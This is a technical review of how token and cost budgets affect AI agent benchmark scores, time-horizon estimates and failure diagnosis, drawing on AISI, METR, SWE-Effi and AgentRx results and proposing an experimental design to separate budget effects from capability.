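McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. They averaged the gains over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
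| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A large gain from raising the token limit means that the usual score partly measures the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The coding gains are small because they are measured from the top of the published range of token limits. Some TerminalBench evaluations allow the equivalent of only 932,000 tokens, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%.

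Hacking tasks can need even more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Caps also distort estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. The usual method, explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a curve to an agent's success rate against the time each task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first and makes the agent look weak specifically at long tasks. AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the 80% horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks from about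 2 hours to 14. Raising the cap also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster.

AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that raising them further doesn't let a model complete harder tasks. It also wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because its budget was too small.

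METR (2026) used a simpler check when it compared agents running in Claude Code, Codex and its own harnesses. It originally gave 8 million tokens to Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million to GPT-5, then plotted the score at every level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. A sudden rise near the cap might mean that agents rushed to submit at the last moment. It might also mean that they sensibly used their whole allowance and submitted just in time, so someone would have to read those runs to tell the difference.

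### Scores that include cost

Agents with similar success rates can use very different amounts of time and money. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of finding bugs in interactive software, Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of tasks and Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%. Grok averaged 12 minutes and $6.41 per task, compared with 102 minutes and $0.76 for Qwen. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 both at 54.0% on a set of 50 software issues, but the full set cost $259 with o4-mini and $1,790 with Claude Opus 4.1.

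*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) combines success and resource use in one number. It plots the share of issues solved against the budget per issue, up to 2 million tokens, and takes the area under the curve, so an issue solved with x tokens scores 1 − x/2,000,000 and a failed one scores zero. The coding system Agentless, using Qwen3-32B, solved 48% of issues with an average of 54,400 tokens, so its score is 48% × (1 − 0.0272) = 46.7%. AutoCodeRover, another system using the same model, scored 37.1%. When the budget was model time instead of tokens, AutoCodeRover scored higher than Agentless, at 33.1% against 29.9%.

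A failed issue scores zero however many tokens the agent uses, so this score doesn't measure how much failures waste. SWE-agent with GPT-4o mini used an average of 8.9 million tokens on failed issues and 1.9 million on solved ones. Its score would have been the same if it had given up on the failed issues immediately. The cost of a failure also depends on the cap, here $1 per issue, because an agent that never gives up will keep spending until it reaches the cap.

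Cost per success includes failures because it divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI found that it fell and then rose as the budget cap increased. A very low cap allows few successes, while a very high one adds spending on runs that can no longer succeed. The lowest point helps an operator choose a cap, but it doesn't show why the remaining runs failed.

Budget utility and natural compliance, the measures from the training study, come closer to separating the two failures because they report solving a task and staying within budget separately. The interval score tests only forecasts, and an agent could forecast its overspending perfectly without preventing it. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) charges tokens, local tests and elapsed time to a single pool of credits, which makes trading them off part of the task. Leading agents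 struggled with these trade-offs.

### Finding the step that ruined the run

Logs can help explain individual failures. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs and had people mark the first mistake that each agent never recovered from. This took 62.5 hours, so they built a system to do it automatically. The system generates checks based on the available tools, the rules of the task and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, one check recounts them in the tool's output. A language model then uses the list of failed checks to identify the unrecovered mistake and assign it one of nine causes.

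AgentRx found the exact failure step in 42.7% of failed retail tasks, compared with 18.8% for an adapted earlier method. Its accuracy was 82.5% on a system for cloud outages, where the typical run has three steps, but about 36% on a general assistant whose typical run has 33 steps.

Running out of budget is not one of the nine causes. Leaving it out is often reasonable, since an agent may reach its cap only because it misread a file much earlier. But poor pacing may involve no single mistake, as when an agent makes twenty sensible searches where five would have been enough. Whether an agent can recover also depends on the cap. Thirty steps on the wrong file may ruin a run limited to 40 steps but not one limited to 150. An investigator can't tell from the log alone whether the agent would have recovered with a larger budget, and would have to resume the run from that point with one to find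 out.

A conspicuous event late in the run can also be mistaken for the cause of the failure. Barke and colleagues describe a case in which an agent went wrong by assuming it had downloaded a PDF, but their diagnostic system attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51. The system could make the same mistake when a run hits a token cap.

### A design that separates the causes

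A direct test would run the same tasks with and without an enforced cap, and vary what the agent is told. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, there would be six groups:

| Enforcement | Told the truth | Told nothing | Told something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | "You have 100,000 tokens" | Unrelated sentence | "You have 400,000 tokens" |
| Uncapped | "You have no token limit" | Unrelated sentence | "You have 100,000 tokens" |

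The unrelated sentence is a placebo. The uncapped groups would still need a very high safety ceiling, and any run that reached it would still be censored, meaning that we would not know how it would have ended. None of the groups should have a forced-submission stage.

Suppose the capped agents solve 50% of tasks when told nothing about their budget and 60% when told their actual limit. Suppose also that the uncapped agents solve 85% when told nothing and 70% when falsely told they have 100,000 tokens. The cap lowers the success rate by 35 points, and disclosing it recovers 10 of them. The 15% of tasks that remain unsolved without a cap are probably beyond the agent. The false limit lowers the uncapped agents' success rate by 15 points, so believing in a limit makes them give up on work they could have finished. If the capped agents also solve 60% when told they have 400,000 tokens, the 10-point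 gain probably comes from mentioning a budget, not from the number.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* covers four of these groups, but with short programs and one small model. It lacks a capped group given a false figure and an uncapped group told there is no limit.

Experimenters should rerun all the tasks, or a random sample of them, several times in every experimental group. Giving the larger budget only to tasks that the agent failed under the cap would save money, but it would exaggerate the benefit of the larger budget, because some of those tasks would succeed on a second attempt even with the same cap.
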